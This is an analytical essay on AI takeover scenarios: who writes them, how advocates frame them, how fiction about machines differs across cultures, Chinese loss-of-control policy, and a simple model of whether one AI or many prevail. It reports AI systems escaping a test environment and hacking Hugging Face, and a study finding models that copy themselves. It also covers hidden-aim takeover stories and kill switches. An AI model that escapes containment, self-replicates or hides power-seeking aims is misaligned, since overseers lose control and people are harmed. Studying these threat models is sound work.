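| DAIR | Powerful institutions build technology that harms marginalised people | Work with those communities, and refuse to build harmful systems |

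Each response would be a sensible answer to the danger beside it but a poor answer to most of the others. Altman's phrase and the headline's "went rogue" refer to the same event, but the first suggests a problem for security staff and the second suggests the beginning of a takeover.

Oldenburg and Papyshev chose one manifesto-like text for each group, which probably makes the groups look more uniform than they are. OpenAI's remarks are about a single incident and are not a manifesto. But none of the four statements stresses a slow loss of control to many AI systems. DAIR comes closest to describing a diffuse failure, though in its account people and institutions still hold the power.

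### After the Hugging Face attack

In its first round of tests, in late July, Engagious cited warnings from Elon Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, in mid-August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of OpenAI's models escaping their test environment and hacking Hugging Face. Engagious reports that this had a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants hadn't heard about the attack, and many were horrified.

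The result is plausible, since a sceptic can more easily accept an event that has happened than an executive's prediction. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script and doesn't say how many people took part, so the effect of the attack alone is uncertain. Participants began mentioning *The Terminator*, *2001* and *Mission: Impossible*, but the new script had already mentioned Hollywood and science fiction.

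Politicians and policy groups used the incident too. The Democratic congressman Greg Casar responded by calling for compulsory independent testing, disclosure of security incidents and international cooperation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed three summer incidents at level 2 on the think tank's scale of loss-of-control risks. But Platformer complained that few people seemed ready to accept what the attack implied.

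Some advocates therefore moved towards stories about hacking and escape, but the wider public had barely noticed the attack a month later. The change was partly tactical, but the attack was also evidence that AI agents can break into a company without anyone telling them to, which is a reason to take cyberattacks more seriously. It is much weaker evidence about whether societies will become dependent on AI.

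There is less evidence of a similar move towards automated AI research. In September, Amodei wrote in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry", and Altman agreed that companies needed to pace development. This made automated research central to the developers' own case for caution. But Engagious's message doesn't mention automated research, and its tests ended in August, so they can't show whether the September calls changed what the public hears.

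### Playing down takeover

People who think takeover unlikely also choose stories that suit their aims. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, but objects to groups that survey the public to find which messages will turn it against AI. He cites a large British study in which messages about extinction mostly failed, while those about warfare and the environment did better.

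Ng then tells a frightening story of his own. He argues that if just one of the fifty states passes a bad law, it could stifle AI development across the country and perhaps the world. He supports a federal rule that would override such laws. He compares fear of AI with fear of nuclear power, which he says oil companies encouraged and which led to millions of deaths from air pollution. His story has a villain, many victims and a single point of failure, much like the takeover stories he rejects.

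Ng may still be right about the law. He runs an AI education company and a fund that starts AI businesses, so he has an interest in light regulation, but safety groups also have an interest in alarming people. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that investors benefit too from grand claims about AI's future, including the claim that they are protecting humanity from extinction. If both hopeful and frightening stories can serve a company, a critic can find a motive behind almost any of them. It would be more useful to know whether people keep telling a story after it stops helping them.

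Tests of optimistic messages need the same scrutiny. Participants in the Engagious groups didn't believe the "techno-optimistic" script's promises about health, food and the economy. But Engagious was looking for a way to promote safety rules and tested that script as the opposing message. A firm working for the other side might have written a more convincing one.

### When an example loses its label

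Advocates can honestly choose a clear example for their audience. A doctor urging a patient to stop smoking may talk about lung cancer and leave out a dozen other diseases, and the patient isn't misled if the doctor calls it one example. *AI Emergency Preparedness* labels its takeover scenario as one example too. A group can also use different examples for different audiences, as long as it believes in all of them.

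The label often gets separated from the story. A headline or short video has little room for it, and people who repeat the story may never have seen the label. A name can also replace the explanation. The title of one campaign film, *Slaughterbots*, became the name of a whole category. *What concerns people about AI*, a survey from October 2025, listed "Slaughterbots" as a separate concern, alongside scams and superintelligence, and defined them as weaponised AI drones.

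A listener who hears many illustrations of one plot may also mistake them for independent forecasts, even if each is labeled as an illustration. One participant in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 interview study, said that the stories in Bostrom's and Tegmark's books make AI risk easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean that "that's actually where the greatest risk lies".

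Advocates can themselves forget that a story was labeled an example and start treating it as the threat to prevent. A government might require a kill switch because of a story about an AI escaping, then consider takeover dealt with, though a switch is little use once hospitals and banks can't function without the AI. A label would be more informative if it compared the story's likelihood with that of other scenarios. A group that thinks takeover through slow dependence is three times as likely as takeover by cyberattack could say so next to its cyberattack story.

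## Who writes the scenarios

The same few people keep appearing in the literature on AI takeover. The thirteen scenarios compared earlier come from nine authors or groups, and seven of the thirteen are by Christiano, Critch, or Kokotajlo and the organisation he leads. If these authors have similar backgrounds and read one another's work, their scenarios might be similar for that reason, regardless of how AI turns out.

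### Two communities that survey themselves

No one seems to have surveyed scenario writers as a group, but many of them belong to or write for two communities that survey their own members, effective altruism and LessWrong. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with limited money and time. LessWrong is a web forum about reasoning and AI that Yudkowsky founded in 2009.

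| | Effective altruists, 2024 | LessWrong users, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2,078 | 279 |
| Live in the United States | 34% | 49% |
| Live in Britain | 14% | 7% |
| Men | 69% | 81% |
| Education | Almost 80% of those who named a university had attended one in the world's top 200 | 70% have at least a bachelor's degree |
| Occupation | Research is the most common career strategy (19%), followed by earning money to donate (15%) | 58% work or study in computing |

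About 7 percent of the effective altruists in Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey 2024* lived in low- and middle-income countries, and about half of these lived in Brazil, India, China and the Philippines. LessWrong held another census in December 2025, but the site's *Surveys* page includes no results from it.

Surveys of AI safety researchers are smaller. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) had about 125 respondents. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* covers organisations instead of individuals. It shows that the largest share of staff at technical organisations work on practical topics, such as aligning language models and stopping users from tricking them into breaking their rules.

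None of these samples closely matches scenario writers. People chose whether to respond, and nobody knows the true make-up of either community. The surveys are probably a fair guide to where the writers live, since at least seven of the nine authors or groups wrote their scenarios in the United States or Britain. They are a worse guide to the writers' occupations. Bostrom is a philosopher, Kokotajlo was studying for a doctorate in philosophy before he worked on AI, and Alexander, who rewrote *AI 2027*, is a psychiatrist.

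### From background to plot

Most LessWrong users are men who work with computers, but that alone doesn't explain why a fictional AI escapes in secret. An explanation also has to show how the writers' background affects the story, which it could do in at least four ways.

Shared reading gives authors the same starting examples. In LessWrong's 2023 census, 38 percent of respondents had read all or nearly all of the *Sequences*, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning. In 2024, 22 percent of respondents had found the site through his novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, more than through any other route. This reading is more closely related to the takeover scenarios than the science fiction AI researchers remember enjoying, because Yudkowsky also wrote some of the best-known arguments about takeover.

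Shared expertise affects which parts of a story authors can fill in. Only seven LessWrong respondents in 2024 worked in law and nine in government. Someone from this community may know how an AI could tamper with its own training, but not how a port assigns berths or why a ministry keeps renewing a bad contract. Their story would then be precise about computers but vague about factories, which is what critics of the escape plot complain about. Unfamiliarity with institutions could also be one reason slow takeovers are hard to write. This is an inference from the surveys, and authors can make up for gaps in their knowledge, as the *AI 2027* team tried to do with war games and outside reviewers.

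Shared funders and venues affect who can keep writing and who finds readers. Christiano, Critch, Kokotajlo and Clymer all posted scenarios on LessWrong or its sister site, the Alignment Forum, where readers' votes determine how prominent a post is. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety work, employed Joe Carlsmith when he wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Even without asking for a particular plot, a funder can influence which scenarios get written by supporting people whose work it finds convincing. They can then spend months on a scenario, while others have to write theirs in their spare time. Funders can also pay for dissent, as Open Philanthropy did in 2023 when it ran a competition for essays that might change its views on AI risk in either direction.

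Deference to early authors narrows the range of scenarios further. The seven scenarios that Clarke and Martin compared in 2021 came from four people, so newcomers who used the comparison as a guide to the subject started from what those four had imagined. Deferring to someone who has thought about a problem for twenty years is often sensible, but it may lead a newcomer who thinks of an unfamiliar scenario to assume that experts have already considered and rejected it.

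Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how such influences work together in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). An epistemic culture is a group's habits for producing knowledge and deciding what to believe. They analysed four of the AI safety community's activities: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a student might discover the subject on a forum, get career advice from people there, win an essay prize, and eventually write research that the next student reads. The study describes how ideas can spread and survive in the community, but doesn't measure whether this changes the plots of takeover stories.

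### A review of 81 papers

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined the assumptions behind academic work on existential risk from AI. On 27 September 2024, they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for work that mentioned AI together with existential risk, catastrophic risk or human extinction, or that mentioned rogue or uncontrollable AI. The search produced 233 results, or 188 without duplicates. They kept 110 after reading the abstracts and 81 after reading the full papers. At least two of the three researchers read each paper and used a shared coding sheet to record how it defined AI, how it dealt with time and probability, and whether it discussed the material, economic and political conditions that AI depends on.

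Many of the papers treated AI as a competitor to humans and measured its progress by the Turing test or by games such as chess and Go. A considerable share defined uncontrollable AI by mental states such as consciousness or sentience. One paper drew the line between the short term and the long term at the moment AI becomes conscious of itself. Numerical predictions were very common, and one author argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100.

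Almost none of the papers discussed chips, server farms, investment or politics. Bareis and colleagues say that AI instead appears as an autonomous agent whose abilities keep growing. They found a few exceptions. David Thorstad argued that hardware limits and falling research productivity make an intelligence explosion unlikely. Another author compared uncontrollable AI to an economy of corporations that already manipulates people to earn a return on capital, which resembles Critch's Production Web.

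The missing infrastructure fits the idea that shared expertise limits what people write, especially as Bareis and colleagues report that most of the authors were computer scientists and engineers. But they are mostly not the people who write takeover scenarios. The review covers only peer-reviewed work, and most scenarios appear in forum posts, websites and popular books. The search also predates *Gradual Disempowerment*, *AI 2027* and the Sable story. A search for "rogue AI" will find papers about AI going rogue, but may miss a study of how companies come to depend on automated suppliers.

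One of the 81 papers applies the ideas of the Catholic theologian Romano Guardini to evil machines. The emphasis on consciousness may come from papers like this. Consciousness matters little in the best-known takeover stories, where an AI can seek more computing power without feeling anything.

Bareis and colleagues are also critics of the field, and they conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible developments that policymakers should prioritise. They describe their findings with phrases such as "a considerable proportion" instead of counts, so readers can't tell how many papers fit each description. They have gaps in their own expertise too, since they give the name of the program that mastered Go as Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, instead of AlphaGo. But they published the full list of papers, so a team with different views could code them again.

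### The ideological account

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres trace these assumptions to a shared ideology. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), they group seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to improve human bodies and minds, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who may live in the distant future. Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence are rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They also say that talk of "safety" helps developers avoid responsibility for present harms.

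This account could help explain which scenarios people write. An author who believes AI will decide the fate of the universe has little reason to write about AI systems that seize one country's ports and lose them fourteen months later.

In 2023, the sociologist James Hughes and the computer scientist Eli Sennesh compared an earlier version of the account to a conspiracy theory and said it ignored left-wing traditions of thinking about the future. Surveys give them some support, since about 70 percent of the effective altruists who responded in 2024 placed themselves on the left. However, people can inherit ideas from a movement whose politics they reject. A more serious problem is that membership in the bundle doesn't predict which kind of story someone will tell, since it includes both Yudkowsky, who wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, and Kurzweil, who looks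 forward to it. A defender of the account could answer that both men expect superintelligence to change everything and disagree only about whether that will be good.

Oldenburg and Papyshev also criticise Gebru's side. They think some critical scholars are fatalistic too, because these scholars describe the harms of AI as so deeply rooted that governing it seems futile.

Ideology may not be the main source of the disagreement about AI risk. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides differed mainly over forecasts and over what causes what, rather than over values. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard human extinction as unacceptable,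 but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

This is only indirect evidence against Gebru and Torres. Ideology can affect which forecasts a person finds believable, and Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why the guests argue as they do. The guests also left more than 40 percent of their value judgements unstated, so the models had to infer them.

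### What an argument's origin can show

Even if Gebru and Torres are right about where these ideas came from, that wouldn't show that an AI can't take over. Rejecting a claim because of its origin is known as the genetic fallacy. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, which works regardless of his politics.

Correlation is useful here because it shows what an origin can tell us. Suppose *n* equally reliable authors each estimate the probability of a takeover scenario, and the correlation between any two authors' errors is *ρ*. The average of their estimates is then as reliable as the average of

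*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent estimates. Nine authors whose errors are unrelated count as nine. If the correlation is 0.1, they count as five, and if it is 0.5, they count as 1.8. With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand authors would count as slightly less than two.

Nobody has measured this correlation for scenario writers. It also concerns shared errors, whereas people with the same training can agree because what they learned is true, as when doctors from the same medical school all recognise a heart attack. But if several connected authors write about a secret escape, their agreement is weaker evidence than that of the same number of strangers who reached the plot separately.

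The same discount applies to scenarios that nobody writes. If nine authors independently left out a combination, that would be some evidence that it is implausible. But if they share most of their blind spots, the omission may be little stronger as evidence than if only two people had made it. Critics of the field are not fully independent of each other either. Bareis and colleagues reach conclusions similar to those of Gebru and Torres, whom they cite.

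### Diffuse failures from the same community

A shared background can't by itself explain why an author writes about secret escapes rather than diffuse failure, because members of this community also wrote most of the stories about diffuse failure. Christiano worked at OpenAI when he wrote *What Failure Looks Like*. Critch had been a researcher at MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, before he wrote about the Production Web. Kulveit, the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, helped build the effective altruism movement in the Czech Republic. They had much the same reading, colleagues and venues as the people who wrote about secret escapes.

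Neither group of writers has produced a well-known story about a takeover that people reverse, or about a narrow system that wins through a single skill. A blind spot shared by everyone in the community could explain these gaps, but it's also possible that everyone correctly saw that such stories make little sense.

Members of the community also disagree sharply about how likely takeover is. Yudkowsky and Soares think human extinction is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent in 2023, and Carlsmith's first estimate of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 was about 5 percent. Researchers surveyed in 2021 also differed widely over which scenarios were most likely. People who simply deferred to Yudkowsky would not have given such different answers. But they mostly disagree about how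 likely the scenarios already written by the community are, and they can do that for years without adding a new one.

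## How imagined AI futures differ between cultures

Many people who never read LessWrong have imagined powerful machines, in other languages and often decades earlier. If they had independently imagined an AI escaping in secret, that would be evidence that escape is a likely route to takeover. But if the most common plot differs between traditions, culture may explain the clustering of scenarios better than anything about AI does.

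The broadest comparison is Cave and Dihal's *Imagining AI* (2023), which has 25 chapters on how different regions picture intelligent machines. DeepMind's ethics unit helped fund the research project that led to the book, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Many stories from these regions are not about takeover, but readers can still compare them by who or what takes power, how fast, and whether the story ends in conquest, coexistence, withdrawal or dependence.

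### Japanese companions and a computer war

Osamu Tezuka's manga *Astro Boy*, which began in 1952, is about a robot boy with a conscience. A scientist builds him to replace a dead son, rejects him because he doesn't grow, and sells him to a circus. A kinder scientist rescues him, and he spends most of the series protecting people. No machine takes power for long, and humans and robots usually end up coexisting, though people often treat the robots badly.

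In Fujiko F. Fujio's *Doraemon*, which began in 1969, a robot cat from the 22nd century moves in with a lazy boy called Nobita and lends him gadgets, which he misuses. The danger is that Nobita will become dependent on Doraemon. In a 1974 chapter, Doraemon has to go home, and Nobita fights the local bully alone to prove he can manage without help. Doraemon returns in the next chapter.

People often cite these two characters as evidence that Japan loves robots, but their creators also wrote about robots as enemies. In one *Astro Boy* story, robots abused by people rebel and try to found their own country. In Tezuka's *Future* (1967), part of his *Phoenix* series, people in the year 3404 live in underground cities and knowingly let computers govern them. Two of the computers disagree about a fugitive and start a nuclear war that destroys every city, though they had not plotted against humanity.

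*Doraemon* also has an invasion story, the film *Nobita and the Steel Troops* (1986), in which robots from another planet come to enslave humans. The heroes win by travelling back in time to have the first robots made less competitive, which is closer to alignment research than to war.

The Japanese government also promoted friendly household robots. In *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* (2018), the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson argued that it did so partly to care for an ageing population without more immigration. The government's campaign is weak evidence of how the public feels about robots.

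### Machine hearts and a patient computer in China

In the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist text more than two thousand years old, a gardener waters his plants by carrying a jar in and out of a well. A student of Confucius recommends a labour-saving device. The gardener replies that people who use machines end up with machine hearts. The harm comes from what relying on the device does to the user, since the device has no will of its own.

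Confucian thought emphasizes roles and relationships, so a Confucian reader might ask whether a machine behaves properly as a carer or an official before asking whether it has a mind. Bing Song, who contributed a chapter on Chinese philosophy to *Imagining AI*, has argued that China's main traditions expect constant change and don't set humans above the rest of nature. On this view, a machine that surpasses people is less of an affront. That might explain a calmer attitude to AI, but it is hard to test, since many Chinese engineers may never have read philosophical texts such as the *Zhuangzi*.

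Recent Chinese fiction includes both gentle and frightening machines. In Xia Jia's short story *Tongtong's Summer* (2014), a robot that looks after an elderly man turns out to be operated remotely by a student. The man learns to operate a robot himself and uses it to keep a friend company. The story ends in coexistence, with a person operating the machine throughout.

The film *The Wandering Earth II* (2023) is much darker. In a scene during the credits, a computer called MOSS reveals that it caused a series of disasters over several decades. It has concluded that the best way to preserve human civilisation is to destroy humanity. MOSS is a single system that hides its aims and works slowly. Only one of the thirteen scenarios compared earlier was coded as having this combination, and that coding was doubtful.

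### Revolt and withdrawal in Eastern Europe

The robots of Čapek's *R.U.R.* conquer the world quickly, but only after people have spent years becoming dependent on them. Čapek returned to this idea in *War with the Newts* (1936), in which intelligent salamanders take over slowly and entirely in the open. People breed the newts for underwater work and arm them. When the newts start demolishing the coasts to make more room for themselves, companies and governments go on supplying them because stopping would cost money.

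Stanisław Lem took almost the opposite approach in *Golem XIV*, which he published in parts between 1973 and 1981. In the story, the American military spends decades and a fortune on ever more intelligent computers to plan its wars. One of them, Golem XIV, has no interest in military supremacy. It lectures scientists on the limitations of the human mind, then stops communicating. It could probably have taken power but didn't want to. Lem's computer is an exception to the usual assumption that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to gather resources, though a story can't show how common such exceptions would be.

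### India, Africa and Latin America

The Bengali writer and film director Satyajit Ray also wrote about a machine that withdraws. In *Compu* (1978), an international team in Japan builds a spherical computer that knows a huge number of facts. It begins to behave in ways its makers didn't plan, announces that it knows what comes after death, and crumbles into dust.

The Tamil blockbuster *Enthiran* (2010) has a more familiar plot. A scientist builds a robot, Chitti, for the Indian army. A rival gives Chitti a chip that makes it destructive, and it builds an army of copies of itself. The scientist removes the chip, and Chitti obeys a court order to dismantle itself. People regain control, which never happens in the thirteen scenarios.

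In several African and Latin American works, the main threat is a foreign or distant owner of the technology. Abeba Birhane argues in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, included in *Imagining AI*, that Western technology companies use digital infrastructure to gain the kind of control over African societies that colonial governments once sought by force. In *Noor* (2021), a novel by the Nigerian-American author Nnedi Okorafor, a corporation has become part of much of Nigerian life, and a fugitive with artificial limbs learns to turn its technology against it.

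Alex Rivera's film *Sleep Dealer* (2008) applies a similar idea to labour. Mexican workers in Tijuana factories plug themselves into a network and operate robots on building sites in the United States, so the country gets their work without admitting them. A company controls the water in the hero's village and protects its dam with armed drones. The hero and a repentant drone pilot destroy the dam, but the factories remain.

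*Noor* and *Sleep Dealer* deal with who owns the machines while everyone else is losing influence, a question that *Gradual Disempowerment* leaves partly open. Neither is about AI takeover as defined here, because people still hold the power.

The table compares the works on the same variables. The coding is this reference's own.

| Work | Who or what takes power | Speed | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
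| *Astro Boy*, main series | nobody | none | coexistence |
| *Doraemon*, main series | nobody | gradual reliance | dependence |
| *Future* | several computers | before the story begins | war and near-extinction |
| *Steel Troops* | an invading robot army, briefly | fast | reversal |
| *Tongtong's Summer* | nobody | none | coexistence |
| *The Wandering Earth II* | one computer (?) | decades | unresolved |
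| *R.U.R.* | many robots | fast, after years of dependence | conquest |
| *Golem XIV* | nobody | none | withdrawal |
| *Compu* | nobody | none | withdrawal |
| *Enthiran* | one robot and its copies, briefly | fast | reversal |
| *Noor* | a corporation | slow (?) | resistance |
| *Sleep Dealer* | companies and armed forces | before the story begins | resistance, with dependence continuing |

The rows illustrate the range of stories, so counting them would prove nothing. They do show that no country has only one kind of story. Tezuka alone wrote about robots as protectors, rebels and rulers, and India produced both Compu and Chitti.

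### What cross-national surveys measure

Surveys can show whether public attitudes differ as much as the fiction does, but few ask about takeover. Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) reports on a survey that asked people in 37 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The survey covered 42,151 adults in 36 countries between February and May 2026, plus separate American samples, according to Pew's *What do young people around the world think about AI?* (2026). In the median country, 37 percent were more concerned and 41 percent felt both equally. Israel was the only country where more people leaned towards excitement than towards concern.

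Gallup published an apparently opposite result a few days later. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed. The wording may account for much of the difference. Someone who is both excited and worried about AI can choose the middle answer in Pew's survey, but might still describe their feelings as positive on balance. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (Ipsos, 2026) reports that AI makes nearly equal numbers of people excited and nervous, and that they are often the same people. People in Asia and Latin America were more likely on average to think AI had more benefits than drawbacks.

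*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports survey results for several of the countries whose fiction appears above. Respondents in 25 countries chose from the same three answers, with 5,023 people surveyed in the United States and 28,333 elsewhere.

| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% |
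| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% |
| Poland | 37% | 42% | 15% |
| Mexico | 35% | 47% | 13% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 36% | 20% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% |

South Korea's figure is even lower than Japan's, although Koreans did not grow up with a national robot hero as famous as Astro Boy. Stories about companion robots may therefore not explain Japan's low figure, even though they seem to fit it. India's low figure partly reflects unfamiliarity with AI, since about a quarter of Indians gave none of the three answers and only 14 percent had heard or read a lot about it.

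Countries rank differently on other survey questions. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) reports the share of Generation Z who called the dangers of AI "very serious". India and the United States tied for first at 40 percent, while China and Italy were at 13 percent and Japan at 12. In Poushter and colleagues' survey of all adults, Italy had been among the most worried countries and India among the least. Age could explain some of the difference, but a theory about Indian or Italian culture that fits one survey may not fit the other.

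Japanese attitudes towards AI and robots are also less friendly than the stereotype. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* describes opinion there as "strikingly pessimistic", based on an earlier Ipsos survey of more than 23,000 adults in 32 countries, about 1,000 of them in Japan. In 2007, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues reported similar results for robots, using a 14-question scale of negative attitudes with 467 people from seven countries. Americans were the most positive, Mexicans were the most negative, and the Japanese were less positive than people assumed. The participants did not represent their countries, because about half came from universities and the rest from online communities for Aibo, Sony's robot dog. However, including so many robot-dog enthusiasts should have made Japanese affection for robots easier to find.

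Factors other than culture, such as income, could also explain differences between countries. In Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026), the median share who were more concerned than excited was 40 percent in high-income countries and 31 percent in middle-income ones. Attitudes can also change faster than a literary tradition. Pew found that the share of Swedes under 35 who were mainly concerned rose from 24 to 45 percent in a single year. Views can also vary more within a country than between countries. In 2025, 46 percent of Israelis under 35 were more excited than concerned, compared with 15 percent of those aged 50 and over. That gap is larger than the gap in excitement between any two countries in the table.

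Worry about AI is also a poor measure of fear of takeover, because someone worried about job losses and someone who expects extinction can give Pew the same answer. South Koreans are among the most likely to expect AI to destroy jobs and increase inequality, yet few are mainly concerned about AI. GZERO Media's article on a 15-country poll mentions fear of losing human control over AI alongside fear of losing jobs. To find out whether national fiction affects fear of takeover, pollsters would have to ask about takeover separately, and ideally about what people think it would look like.

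### Loss of control in Chinese documents

Chinese experts have discussed loss of control more directly. In September 2025, two bodies under China's internet regulator released version 2.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework. Specialists from universities, research laboratories and companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed to it (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). The framework is not binding, but its first version led to a draft plan for technical standards within four months.

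The framework's appendix on trustworthy AI puts loss of control first and requires humans to keep the final decision at critical stages. For "extreme situations", it suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control", similar to the kill switch that American campaigners have tested with voters. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote that the framework's aims included protecting humanity's long-term survival, according to China Daily (2025).

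The first version, from 2024, had already described a future AI that might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with humans for control. Apart from self-awareness, this closely resembles the standard English-language argument. Version 2.0 also includes a diffuse danger. Its drafters expect demand for traditional labour to fall sharply as AI reduces the value of human work, which is also the starting point of *Gradual Disempowerment*. They also worry that reliance on AI could erode people's ability to learn and create.

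The resemblance can't show how much of this came from English-language work. Chinese officials also have their own reasons to care about control. Sheehan and Singer observe that an AI that escaped human control would also escape the Communist Party's control. So far, China has made binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content, and loss of control is one of nearly thirty risks in the framework.

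Borrowing is easier to document in research. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed on red lines for AI that included self-replication, power-seeking and deception. In *Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems Achieve Self-Replication with No Human Intervention* (2025), Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University followed the protocol used in evaluations by OpenAI and Google DeepMind and reported that 11 of 32 systems could copy themselves. For its 2025 report on frontier risks, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested models for deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research, categories that also appear in American companies' safety policies. A 2026 update kept all three.

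Pan and colleagues therefore tested an idea that others had already made prominent. Their choice to test copying adds little to the case that it is the most likely first step of a takeover. But their results are new evidence, because they ran their own experiments and disagreed with the American companies about how close the danger was.

### What agreement between cultures would prove

Suppose a tradition has a 60 percent chance of producing the secret escape if that really is the most likely kind of takeover, and a 30 percent chance if it isn't. Each independent tradition that produces the plot then doubles the odds in favour of the plausibility explanation. Four of them would multiply the odds by

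2⁴ = 16.

If three of the four learned the plot from films made in the fourth, the factor would be only about 2.

The traditions have been borrowing from one another for a century. A Tokyo theatre staged the Czech play *R.U.R.* in 1924. Tezuka said that a still from Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* had inspired his own manga of that name, in which robots also revolt. MOSS, the computer in the Chinese film *The Wandering Earth*, watches the crew of its space station through a red lens, much as HAL does in *2001*. Hollywood has borrowed too, as *The Matrix* did from the Japanese film *Ghost in the Shell*. Older stories, such as the one in the *Zhuangzi* about a gardener who refuses to use a machine to draw water, are more independent, but their writers had no reason to think about computers.

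In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) argues that one culture's dominant story can exclude other stories without refuting them, by making them hard to think of. She thinks Silicon Valley's stories about its own purpose are specific to its culture and were probably shaped most by English-language science fiction from the mid-twentieth century. She compares the loss of alternatives to German scientific forestry, which replaced mixed woodland with rows of timber trees and did well for decades before the soil and the trees began to fail. These stories don't seem to dominate completely, at least among novelists and film-makers, since Tezuka and the makers of *The Wandering Earth II* knew the American films and still wrote other kinds of takeover.

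Differences between traditions are ambiguous evidence as well. A children's comic about a helpful robot cat is not a forecast, so the absence of secret escapes doesn't mean its author found them unlikely. Writers in different places may also be answering different questions. If foreign companies own most of the AI used in Nigeria, a Nigerian novelist who expects power to go to a foreign company may be right about Nigeria. An American novelist who expects a laboratory to lose control of its own AI could also be right, because most of the leading laboratories are in America.

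A plot's existence is easier to interpret than its frequency. *The Wandering Earth II* was one of the most successful Chinese films of 2023, so millions of people can evidently enjoy a story that includes a slow, hidden takeover by one system. The film had the advantage of being able to fill its story with disasters and reveal the takeover as a surprise at the end. A forecaster using the same plot would have to explain how a computer could cause disasters for decades without anyone tracing them back to it.

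## Reasons the missing combinations may be implausible

Some forecasters may have tried to write about a slow, hidden takeover by one computer and given up because they couldn't make it plausible. According to the plausibility explanation, many gaps in the literature have a similar cause. The variables that describe a takeover constrain one another, so fixing one makes some values of the others unlikely.

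If one AI suddenly leaps ahead, its rivals have no time to catch up, and a single system probably ends up in power. If progress is slow, competitors can copy the leader, and power is spread among many systems. An AI that reveals hostile goals while it is weak risks being shut down, so a lone AI has to hide them. The two crowded clusters of stories would then be roughly the combinations left after authors discard those that don't fit together.

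### Lead times and the number of systems

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call the question of whether one superintelligence or many will shape the future the polarity problem. In their simplest model, the first AI tries to disable the second before the second can protect itself. Let *L* be how far the second AI starts behind the first, *A* the time an attack takes, and *D* the time a defence takes. Each AI also needs a time *T* after it comes into existence before it can do either. The first AI wins if its attack is ready before the other's defence:

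*T* + *A* < *L* + *T* + *D*, or simply *A* < *L* + *D*.

In this model, the time each AI takes to become dangerous, *T*, cancels out, so it has no effect on how many AIs remain. Bostrom had argued that it does, using an example in which the leader is six months ahead. An AI in his example needs nine months to reach the point where it does most of the work of improving itself, then three more to become strongly superintelligent. The leader therefore becomes strongly superintelligent three months before its rival can do most of the work of improving itself. The model leaves out this advantage because it assumes that a completed defence always works, however capable the attacker. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the course of takeoff could matter without that assumption.

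The chance that a single system wins depends heavily on the lag between the two AIs. With an average lag of 60 days, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, one system almost certainly wins. With a lag of 15 days, an attack time of 30 and a defence time of 3, the probability is about 0.3 percent. (The unit of days is added here, and both cases assume little uncertainty about the times.) A sudden jump by one laboratory creates a long lag, but fast progress across a whole industry may not, so fast takeoff favours a single system only if the others don't speed up too.

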